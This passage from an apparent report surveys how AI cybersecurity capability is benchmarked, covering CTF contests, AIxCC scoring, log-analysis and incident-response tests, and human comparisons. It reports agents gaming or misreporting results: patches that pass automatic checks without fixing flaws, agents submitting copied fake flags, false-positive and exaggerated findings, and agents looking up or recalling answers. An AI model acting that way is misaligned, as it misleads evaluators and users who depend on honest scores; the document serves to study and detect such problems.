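In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. A ranking taken after one hour would have made it look much more capable. In the Hack The Box contest, a late start lowered Claude's rank. Anthropic started it 32 minutes late and estimates that it would otherwise have placed 22nd.

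These results are for models from 2025, and AI entries have since become more ambitious. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), a red-team member's account of the March 2026 western regional final, describes an all-AI team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. Two Anthropic research fellows entered the team, which defended the same network and received the same extra tasks as the student teams.

AI agents also helped the attackers in 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (May 2026) reported that a red-team veteran had used them against a student team's network in San Antonio. It concluded that AI could not yet match experienced professionals or even the most promising students. The article predates GPT-6 Astra and its success on Zero Energy, although Zero Energy tested only attack.

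### Locked Shields

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence has organised the Locked Shields exercise every year since 2010. Over two days, each team defends the systems of a fictional country against a live red team. According to *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025), each team's network has more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including industrial equipment and mobile networks. Teams earn points for resisting attacks, keeping services available and reporting incidents.

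Teams secure their systems before the attack, detect and respond to intrusions, document what happened and restore damaged machines. This covers more of a defender's job than counting minutes of control would, but the combined score is harder to interpret because a team that writes excellent reports could outrank one that is better at stopping attacks.

Researchers have tried out automated defense at the Partners' Run, the rehearsal for the main exercise. In March 2026, 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks there. USTP's *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) lists among the teams a Joint AI Research Team from the NATO centre, the Swiss defense agency armasuisse and the Netherlands Defence Academy.

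Pihelgas (2026), who has worked with that team, describes using agents to sort alerts, add context and identify the incidents most likely to interrupt services. In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at a different time. Sharing the first discovery could have warned the others much sooner. His account gives no score for the AI team, so readers can't use it to compare the agents' performance with people's. The security conference Swiss Cyber Storm describes the Swiss-led project's systems as early-stage prototypes.

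As part of the project, Dijk and colleagues also publicly released labelled records from the 2024 Partners' Run, covering 31.6 hours and 20 million network connections. Researchers can use them to test whether a system recognises attacks. In these records, a widely used detection program raised many alarms during periods with no malicious activity. Like the saved attacks in CyberDual, the records can't react to a defender, so they test detection but not the ability to keep control.

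The live exercise provides that reaction, but it happens only once a year and its attacks depend on human experts, whose time is scarce. Dijk and colleagues therefore want a repeatable test environment where automated attackers replace the red team, so that researchers can measure a defending system several times a year.

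## Measuring defense on its own

A repeatable test of defense needs something to score, but a defender rarely produces anything like a flag. When a defense succeeds, often nothing happens, but the result is the same when nobody attacks or when the network was already hard to enter, as in one of the exercises in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

A designer can plant an attack for a detector to find, but must also count false alarms. Suppose a company's computers record 100,000 events in a day, and 100 of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If an analyst spends five minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them all will take about 83 hours.

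Repairs can also do harm, as when deleting a faulty feature removes the vulnerability but leaves customers without the feature. Availability checks guard against this in matches, and a separate test of repair needs a similar check.

Researchers have mostly tested one part of defense at a time: repairing software, spotting an intruder in logs, or responding to an attack in progress.

### Finding and fixing flaws

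The easiest way to score a repair is to compare it with the developers' fix. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) gave models a vulnerable function and measured how closely their rewritten code resembled that fix. This doesn't require running the code, but a correct repair that looks different loses points, and a near-copy of the fix that leaves the flaw in place can score well.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), held from 2023 to 2025, ran the repaired programs instead. Unlike in its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge, entrants did not attack one another. Each team built a system that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which members of the winning team helped write, describes the final. Seven of the original 42 teams took part, and their systems ran for about 143 hours. The organizers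 hid 63 vulnerabilities in C and Java programs, and wrote most of the vulnerabilities themselves so that models could not have memorized them.

DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) lists four ways to earn points:

- An input that reliably crashes the program, which proves that a vulnerability exists, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6.
- A correct verdict on a warning from a code scanner, which might be a false alarm, earned up to 1.
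- A bundle that linked findings about the same flaw earned up to 7, but a wrong link could cost as many.

Crashing inputs, patches and verdicts lost value over time:

value = maximum × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

A system that submitted both a crashing input and a patch at the halfway point would earn 75% of the maximum for each, or 1.5 points for the input and 4.5 for the patch. Linking them correctly would add half of their combined value, or 3 points, for a total of 9.

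A patch scored only if it compiled, passed the program's functional tests and removed a vulnerability. The organisers tested patches against crashing inputs from every team as well as their own, which made it harder to score by blocking one particular input. They also banned what they called "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a flaw. For example, if a program releases the same piece of memory twice, removing every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but no maintainer would accept such a patch.

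In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw existed before it could earn points for fixing it, which put systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them at a disadvantage. The final dropped this requirement, so the patch score became a cleaner measure of repair.

Finally, the organisers multiplied the points for each program by an accuracy term:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

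Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. Duplicate patches counted as inaccurate, but duplicate crashing inputs did not. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%. This penalty is lenient, because a maintainer who received one bad patch for every good one would have to review twice as many, which is probably a much bigger burden than a 6% penalty reflects.

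### What the final scores measured

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

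DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" here means one successful submission, which could be just a correct verdict on a warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted as patched, although that money also paid for finding flaws and for several teams to work on the same ones.

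The table combines accuracy figures from *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, with the penalties that Zhang, Park and colleagues calculated.

| Team | Final score | Accurate submissions | Points lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 |
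| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1.1 |

The accuracy penalty changed the order once. Theori would have finished second without it.

Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to whether their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for discovery but lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software. A low score in this contest is therefore weak evidence that a team's methods were poor, though the failures still matter to someone who wants a system that can run unattended for six days.

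The contest also tested whether systems could recognise false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 scanner warnings, five of them wrong. 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 correctly and Shellphish nine. Three other teams mainly endorsed warnings they could match to a crash they had found themselves. They made few mistakes this way, but they could not reject a false warning.

### Patches that pass every automatic check

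Functional tests check only what their writers thought of. To see how much these tests miss, Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two patching agents the 63 planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that also passed review |
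|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 |

With automatic checks alone, the simpler agent would have scored higher, and both agents would have appeared to repair more than 80% of the flaws. Review found that each had repaired about half. Some patches stopped a program from looping forever by adding an arbitrary limit, without fixing the cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of images the wrong colors.

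These agents used models from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Benchmark designers would still face the problem, because a stronger model could also produce wrong patches that are harder to spot. Review took about one person-week per agent. A designer who can't spend that long on every entrant could review a random sample and report the rejection rate beside the automatic score.

### Finding an intruder in the logs

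Most companies can't repair all the software they use, so they also employ analysts who search system logs for signs of an attack. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) turns this work into something close to a CTF by treating every malicious event as a flag.

The benchmark is built from recordings of 106 real attack procedures. A simulator combines these into longer campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names of people and machines. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records but no guiding questions. It queries the database and submits the exact time of each event it considers malicious. A program compares the answers with a key based on Sigma rules, a public format for describing suspicious log entries.

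In April 2026, the researchers tested five models on 26 campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it correctly flagged only 3.8% of malicious events on average. No model found all the events in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every tactic, a category of attacker behavior such as gaining first access or stealing data. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it in none. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, a larger round of tests covered 11 models in more than 880 runs, and none of the models passed.

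Security Today (2026) reported a much higher figure for Opus 4.6, an average of 46% of the evidence for each tactic. Both figures can be right if some tactics leave far more log entries than others. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 events in one tactic and 10 in another, and an agent finds 30 of the first and 9 of the second. It has found 3.9% of all events, but its average across the two tactics is 46.5%. An analyst may need only a few events to realise that an attack is under way, so the average across tactics is arguably more useful in practice. The share of all events matters more to someone who has to trace everything the attacker touched.

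The pass mark is based only on the share of malicious events found, so an agent that flagged every record would pass. A buyer would also need to know how many of an agent's flags were wrong. The choice of answer key also affects the score, because an agent might get no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule described.

The researchers' company, Simbian, sells AI for security operations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models fail without extra help. Simbian stated in its press release that its own system reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites, but that figure and the models' results come from different settings.

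Other tests guide models through the investigation. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) leads them through a standard sequence of tasks. A model that does well on it can carry out the steps of an investigation, but may not know where to begin in a database of 100,000 records.

### What a response costs

A defender that suspects an intrusion can shut down or disconnect machines, but this disrupts the people who use them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) penalized defenders for this disruption.

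Their range had 37 virtual machines, and an automated attacker had two hours to spread through it. The network's designers rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity (keeping its data correct) and availability. At each time step, the defender's cost was

cost = Σ (confidentiality + integrity) for machines the attacker controls + Σ availability for machines the defender has shut down

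Cutting a machine off from other parts of the network carried half the penalty of shutting it down. Suppose a server has a rating of 4 on all three scales. The penalty is 8 per step if an attacker takes it and 4 if the defender shuts it down. Leaving aside the other machines an attacker could reach from it, shutting it down in advance lowers the expected penalty only if the attacker would otherwise have had more than a 50% chance of taking it.

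Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes, none with a language model as the defender. One defender followed a simple rule and acted on every alert. Two others had learned by trial and error in a simulator. The first trained on accurate alerts and became aggressive, while the second trained on alerts that were sometimes wrong and became cautious. Five people with experience in log analysis also tried the task.

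The table shows average costs when simulated employees were using the network. The roaming attacker explored widely, and the focused attacker headed for the payroll server.

| Defender | Attacker | Attack cost | Availability cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Roaming | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | Roaming | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Aggressive agent | Roaming | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
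| Cautious agent | Roaming | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | Roaming | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |
| None | Focused | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | Focused | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Aggressive agent | Focused | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Cautious agent | Focused | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | Focused | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Against the roaming attacker, the aggressive agent suffered 40% less damage than the cautious one but caused more than twice as much disruption. A benchmark that counted only captured machines would have preferred it. On these figures, damage from the attack would have to count 5.7 times as heavily before the aggressive agent had the lower total:

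(12,456 − 5,565) / (3,032 − 1,815) ≈ 5.7

Against the focused attacker, the same calculation gives about 35.

False alarms caused much of the disruption. Without the simulated employees, whose ordinary work set off alerts, the aggressive agent's total against the focused attacker fell from the 13,205 in the table to 6,307. The five human volunteers were much better at ignoring false alerts, but they are too few to show how well analysts in general would do.

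Doing nothing had a lower cost than any automated defense against the focused attacker, because that attacker took few valuable machines. Few companies would leave a payroll server undefended on that basis. Ratings from 1 to 5 may be too narrow to reflect how much worse a serious breach can be than an outage. Nyberg and colleagues warn that a single cost figure may miss what an organisation needs. A designer can address this by publishing both costs separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

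The attacker's strategy affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied, much as a CAGE 4 defender's score depended on its opponent. If the researchers had tested with only the focused attacker, they would have concluded that automated defense was worse than no defense.

### Whether good attackers make good defenders

The range study penalizes disruption but does not count the cost of running the defender. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) measured what language models achieve for a given amount of money in both attack and defense. It used 39 Cybench challenges for attack and BOTS v1 for defense. BOTS v1 is a public set of 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which models answer by searching security logs. Each incorrect answer reveals a hint, if one is available, and lowers the points for a later correct answer.

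The main runs had a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The table shows three models that refused few or none of the tasks.

| Model | Cybench solved | Cost per solve | BOTS points earned | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 was the best and cheapest at attack, while Opus 4.8 was the best and cheapest at defense. Refusals can't explain Opus 4.8's lower attack score, because it would have reached only about 80% even if it had solved every challenge it refused.

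For some other models, refusals determined the result. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts and scored zero, but earned 88.4% of the defense points. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the attack challenges at first and 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Its defense score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the two runs. Verification may not explain either change, because OpenAI's systems could have changed between runs.

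Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 in the defense ranking may owe as much to what it already knew or could guess as to its skill in searching the logs. Kassianik and colleagues asked the models the BOTS questions again without any access to the logs, but still gave them the answers to earlier questions where the main test did. Opus 4.8 earned 74.8% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 62.1%, a gap of 12.7 points, compared with 12.9 when they had the logs. The comparison is rough because each model had only one run without the logs, and Opus 4.8's higher score in that run left it less room to improve.

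Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attackers more than defenders. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased Opus 4.8's attack score by 18.8 points and its defense score by only 2.6. But Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the defense points at the lower limit, which left it little room to improve, and GPT-5.5 gained more in defense (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6). DeepSeek V4 Flash provides better evidence because it had plenty of room to improve. Doubling its defense limit to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point, even though it made more searches.

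The costs cover model use and paid lookups but not the analysts' time to check the answers, so a cheap model that is often wrong could cost more than these figures. BOTS also specifies what the model should look for, which may be why scores there are so much higher than on the Cyber Defense Benchmark.

### Separate tasks or live matches

Separate tasks help explain why an agent failed. If an agent loses every flag in a CyberArena match, it may have missed the weakness, written a bad patch or patched too late. AIxCC scored discovery and repair separately, which lets a designer tell a missed weakness from a bad patch.

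A benchmark can test whether a repair comes in time only if it includes a live opponent. In the CyberArena match described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 patched at 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost its flag. Under AIxCC's rules, where the shorter tasks lasted six hours, the same delay would have reduced a correct patch's value by less than 3%.

A company that wants a model to suggest patches for its engineers to review can rely mainly on separate repair tasks, as long as people check some of the patches. If it plans to let an agent shut down machines overnight, it also needs live tests, ideally with simulated employees using the network. Live tests cost more and are harder to interpret, so it makes sense to save them for agents that have done well on the separate tasks.

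## Checking scores against human results and real security work

Separate tasks and live matches both use environments built for the test. A company that pays for security work wants to know whether a high score predicts useful results on its own systems. Evaluators have looked for evidence by giving people and agents the same challenges, testing agents on real software, and running agents on a working network.

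### People and agents on the same challenges

RAND used one set of challenges before and after a large change in AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Each of the three challenges was a complete chain of attack steps.

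Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the gains were generally not statistically significant. A trial of this size can miss a real effect. Suppose 40 novices with AI and 40 without it attempt a chain, and about half of each group finish. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is

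1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.22

A true gain of 18 points would fall inside that margin. Refusals may also have held people back, since half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. Solving the whole set cost less than $20. The person running it used no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

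Within months, tasks that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial took little effort to solve. The comparison can't separate the effect of better models from that of the harness, because both changed. Chatbot users had to carry out the advice themselves, while Claude Code ran its own commands. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on changes a different model had already made to the target. Evaluators who want independent results have to restore the target after every run.

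### Results from large contests

Hack The Box has compared much larger groups. In the NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, the best human team solved 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026) discusses this result alongside its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a later contest.

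Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. People supervised the agents on the AI teams, so the contest did not test agents working alone.

A human team came first, but this is weak evidence that people were better, because there were eight times as many human teams as AI teams. If both groups had the same distribution of ability, the best of the 1,078 teams would have been human 89% of the time (958/1,078). It is fairer to compare the top 5% of each group, where the AI teams' solve rate was 1.69 times the human teams' rate and the AI teams worked three to four times as fast.

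Across all teams, Hack The Box reports that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate. It calculates the ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Take two challenges as an illustration:

| Challenge | AI teams | Human teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Harder | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |
| Average | 27% | 12.75% | 5 |

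The average ratio is 5, but the AI teams' average solve rate is only 2.1 times the human teams' rate. When Hack The Box counted only teams that had solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

Teams in the 2026 event could include both people and AI agents, so it was not a contest between the two. Accounts registered for agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams and earned 4.6% of all points. Hack The Box acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the teams' success. These figures also don't measure how much people used AI through their own accounts.

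Researchers can also enter a model in an ordinary contest, as Anthropic did with Claude. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in a leading contest whose challenges were new, which rules out contamination. GPT-5 placed 25th, ahead of 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, or 97% of the 715 that registered. A contest percentile therefore means little unless readers know which teams it counts.

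### How contestants' use of AI spoils the baseline

A human baseline is useful only if people produced it. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, the student contest that Claude entered in 2025. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares picoCTF's 2026 results with those of the previous five years.

| Measure | 2021 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% to 92% | 100% |
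| Hard challenges solved across the field | 5% to 7% in most years | Over 18% |
| Median time to the first solve of a hard challenge | 40 to 340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 | 0 |

Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most likely cause, although they could not see which tools people used. They argue that the challenges were as hard as before and that leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because leaks usually lead to late bursts of solves among weaker teams and these solves came in the opening minutes.

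Kearns and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that a stronger field of entrants is not the explanation. Among people who competed again before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues say that more talented entrants would have raised everyone's performance. But percentile rank is relative, so an influx of strong newcomers would also lower returning players' ranks. More direct evidence of agent use comes from several contestants who wrote to the organisers to explain that their agents had copied fake flags from public websites and submitted them.

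Other contests show the same change. For *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy. The organisers replied that models were not much help and no policy was needed. The researchers' own agent later solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes. At another contest, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes, a game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person.

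Cybench rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. If a designer did the same with 2026 contests, some of those times would come from teams using AI agents. The benchmark would then partly compare agents with other agents, and hard tasks would look easy.

Even without AI, the fastest time is a poor guide to how long ordinary experts take, as Peters (2025) acknowledges in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. On one challenge that Reworr and colleagues studied, GPT-5 took 35 minutes, the fastest human team took 25 minutes, and the median human time was 5 hours 52 minutes. GPT-5 therefore took 40% longer than the fastest team but was about ten times as fast as the median. The median probably overstates working time, because the clock started when the organisers published the challenge, whether or not a team was working on it.

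Evaluators can avoid these problems by timing experts themselves. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study involving ten professionals. The study estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Longer tasks need more of the experts' time, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks in its own study.

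### Real software with no planted flaw

Human comparisons show how hard a task is, but the task may still be artificial. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (2026) introduces a benchmark of real phones, databases, browsers and other products. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. Irregular fixes the system, the agent's starting position and the objective, such as reading a protected file. A hidden flag proves success because it becomes readable only when the agent reaches the objective.

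Since nobody knows the attack route in advance, Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty. It considers how closely experts have examined the code, how many steps an attack is likely to need and how strong the defenses are. It then compares these predictions with the models' results.

Software gets updated and its flaws become public, so Irregular compares models only when it tests them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. On a later version with 226 challenges, Irregular found that Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's original 10% would exaggerate the difference.

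| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predicted levels don't match how difficult the challenges were for these models. The results are much better evidence that Astra outperforms Sol than that either model has reached a particular level of difficulty.

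Some of the successes are direct evidence that the models can attack real products. Both models found previously unknown flaws in widely used databases and phones. But each result depends on which protections were active. Astra ran its own code through a flaw in a common browser after Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. In an ordinary installation, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular also tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.

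In another case, Sol got its first lead from a fix developers had added to a project's public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol captured the flag about five hours after the fix appeared, and users did not receive the fixed version until four days later. A real attacker could do the same, but Sol did not discover the weakness unaided.

### Ten professionals and a university network

FrontierCyber gives an agent one objective at a time, whereas a penetration tester, someone an organisation pays to break into its systems, has to decide what is worth attacking. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a trial on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. The agents included ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness,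 which runs several agents in parallel and checks their findings before submitting them. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

The score for each weakness was

score = technical complexity + severity weight

Each weakness scored its complexity plus a severity weight, which ran from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity was the difficulty of finding the weakness plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If a participant confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, complexity was instead the difficulty of finding it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. A critical flaw rated 5 for both kinds of difficulty would therefore earn 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 points if exploited and 5 − 1 + 8 = 12 if only confirmed.

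A version of ARTEMIS that combined several models scored 95.2 and finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The winner scored 111.4, but had studied the public part of the network before receiving the test machine. The ranking also depends on how the score weights severity and complexity. On severity alone, ARTEMIS would still have been second, but behind a different person. On complexity alone, it would have been third.

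Lin and colleagues also directly compare a CTF benchmark with work on a live network, which is rare. The table below includes CyAgent, an older harness used with Cybench.

| Harness and model | Cybench | Network score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

With GPT-5, the two harnesses were about one task apart on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent on the network. Of the two models run in CyAgent, the one with the lower Cybench score did slightly better on the network. Three entries with one network run each can't show how well Cybench predicts real work in general, but they suggest that a harness can add little on short puzzles and a great deal over ten hours, when an agent has to keep track of many leads.

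ARTEMIS also differed from the professionals in what it found and missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required using a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals did not, because the professionals' browsers refused to open its page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main problem had been knowing where to look.

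The version that cost $18 an hour used GPT-5 alone and finished seventh. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The figures for both versions cover only model use, not the time of the team member who watched the agents throughout.

The network was real, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have stopped. Professional tests also usually last one or two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on what they find.

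### Work without a flag

Participants in the ARTEMIS trial had no flags to confirm that a finding was genuine. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid reports. The better version of ARTEMIS got 2 of its 11 reports wrong, and the GPT-5 version got 5 of 11 wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports.

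Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes the same problem. The researchers built ten websites based on real security failures and tested three models from 2025 on them. The models solved nine when they had a flag to find, six of them for less than $1 per success. Agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings when they had no clear sign of success. The researchers give no error rate, so the ARTEMIS figures are a better guide to the size of the problem.

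A flag also signals to the agent that partial progress is not enough, so the agent keeps working. Naming the target helps too. In tests that kept the flags but had agents search the whole domain, the agents found fewer flags and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

In a real investigation, an agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on three locations the researchers had given it, and found nothing. A person then searched more widely and within about five minutes found an exposed administration page with a default password. The person had already watched the agent fail, which probably helped, and this is a single case with an older model.

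### What each check covers

| Check | Human comparison | System | Flag | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Novices and technical users | Prepared challenges | Yes | No |
| NeuroGrid | 958 teams | Prepared challenges | Yes | No |
| Web security study | One experienced tester | Copies of real failures | Yes | No |
| FrontierCyber | None | Real products in a laboratory | Yes | No |
| ARTEMIS trial | Ten professionals | Working network | No | Staff watched but let the test continue |

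A buyer who wants an agent to look for flaws in one product can learn most from FrontierCyber. The ARTEMIS trial is more relevant if the agent will search a whole company for flaws and write reports. None of these checks shows whether an agent could evade active defenders.

### Whether real attacks are simpler than the tests

Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges. Criminals want easy money and can still get it from flaws that have been public for years, so they have little reason to look for new ones. Lin and colleagues likewise write that most real breaches involve methods such as reusing stolen passwords, tricking users and exploiting outdated software. On this view, a model could fail every hard puzzle and still be useful to a criminal. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, for example, only one of 18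 models completed a full attack, but 17 got into the network.

The argument for hard challenges is that they show the limit of what a model can do. Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach, because that level determines how serious an attack it could carry out. A government deciding whether a model threatens hardened systems needs to know that limit. Models would also soon solve nearly all of a test made only of common weaknesses.

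But a model that can solve hard problems may still fail at easier ones. In the web security study, agents sometimes tried sophisticated attacks while missing a folder that the site had left open to the public. On FrontierCyber, Sol solved a smaller share of Easy challenges than Hard ones.

Measuring the risk of ordinary crime therefore requires separate tests of common weaknesses that also report the cost of each success, which Sanabria found missing from Booz Allen's index. RAND found that someone with no security knowledge could solve a whole set of challenges for under $20. For a small firm with old, unpatched servers, that finding is more relevant than whether any model can solve an Elite challenge.

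## Keeping scores honest

Comparing an agent's score with human results or real attacks makes sense only if the agent did the work the flag is meant to prove. A pass can mislead in four ways, and each leaves different signs.

| What went wrong | Sign in the results | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The solution was in the training data | Higher scores on tasks older than the model's knowledge cutoff | The agent states the flag without having found it |
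| The agent looked up the solution | Higher scores with internet access | A search that names the contest or challenge |
| The agent used an unintended route | Several models pass a hard task easily | The flag appears before any real attack |
| The task was broken | Every model fails, or every model passes | The target does not respond, or the check accepts a failed attack |

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes lookup from contamination because an agent can find a task's solution online even if the task is newer than its model's training data.

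These problems can also combine. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which the agent could not reach the file or server it needed. In one, the model called the challenge well known and stated the flag from memory. In the other, the agent found the organisers' published solution. Both runs counted as solved, although an agent that only attacked the target would have scored zero.

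### How often agents look for the answer

In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model tried every task once under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 traces. The agents had web search tools, and the tasks came from contests held between 2022 and 2024.

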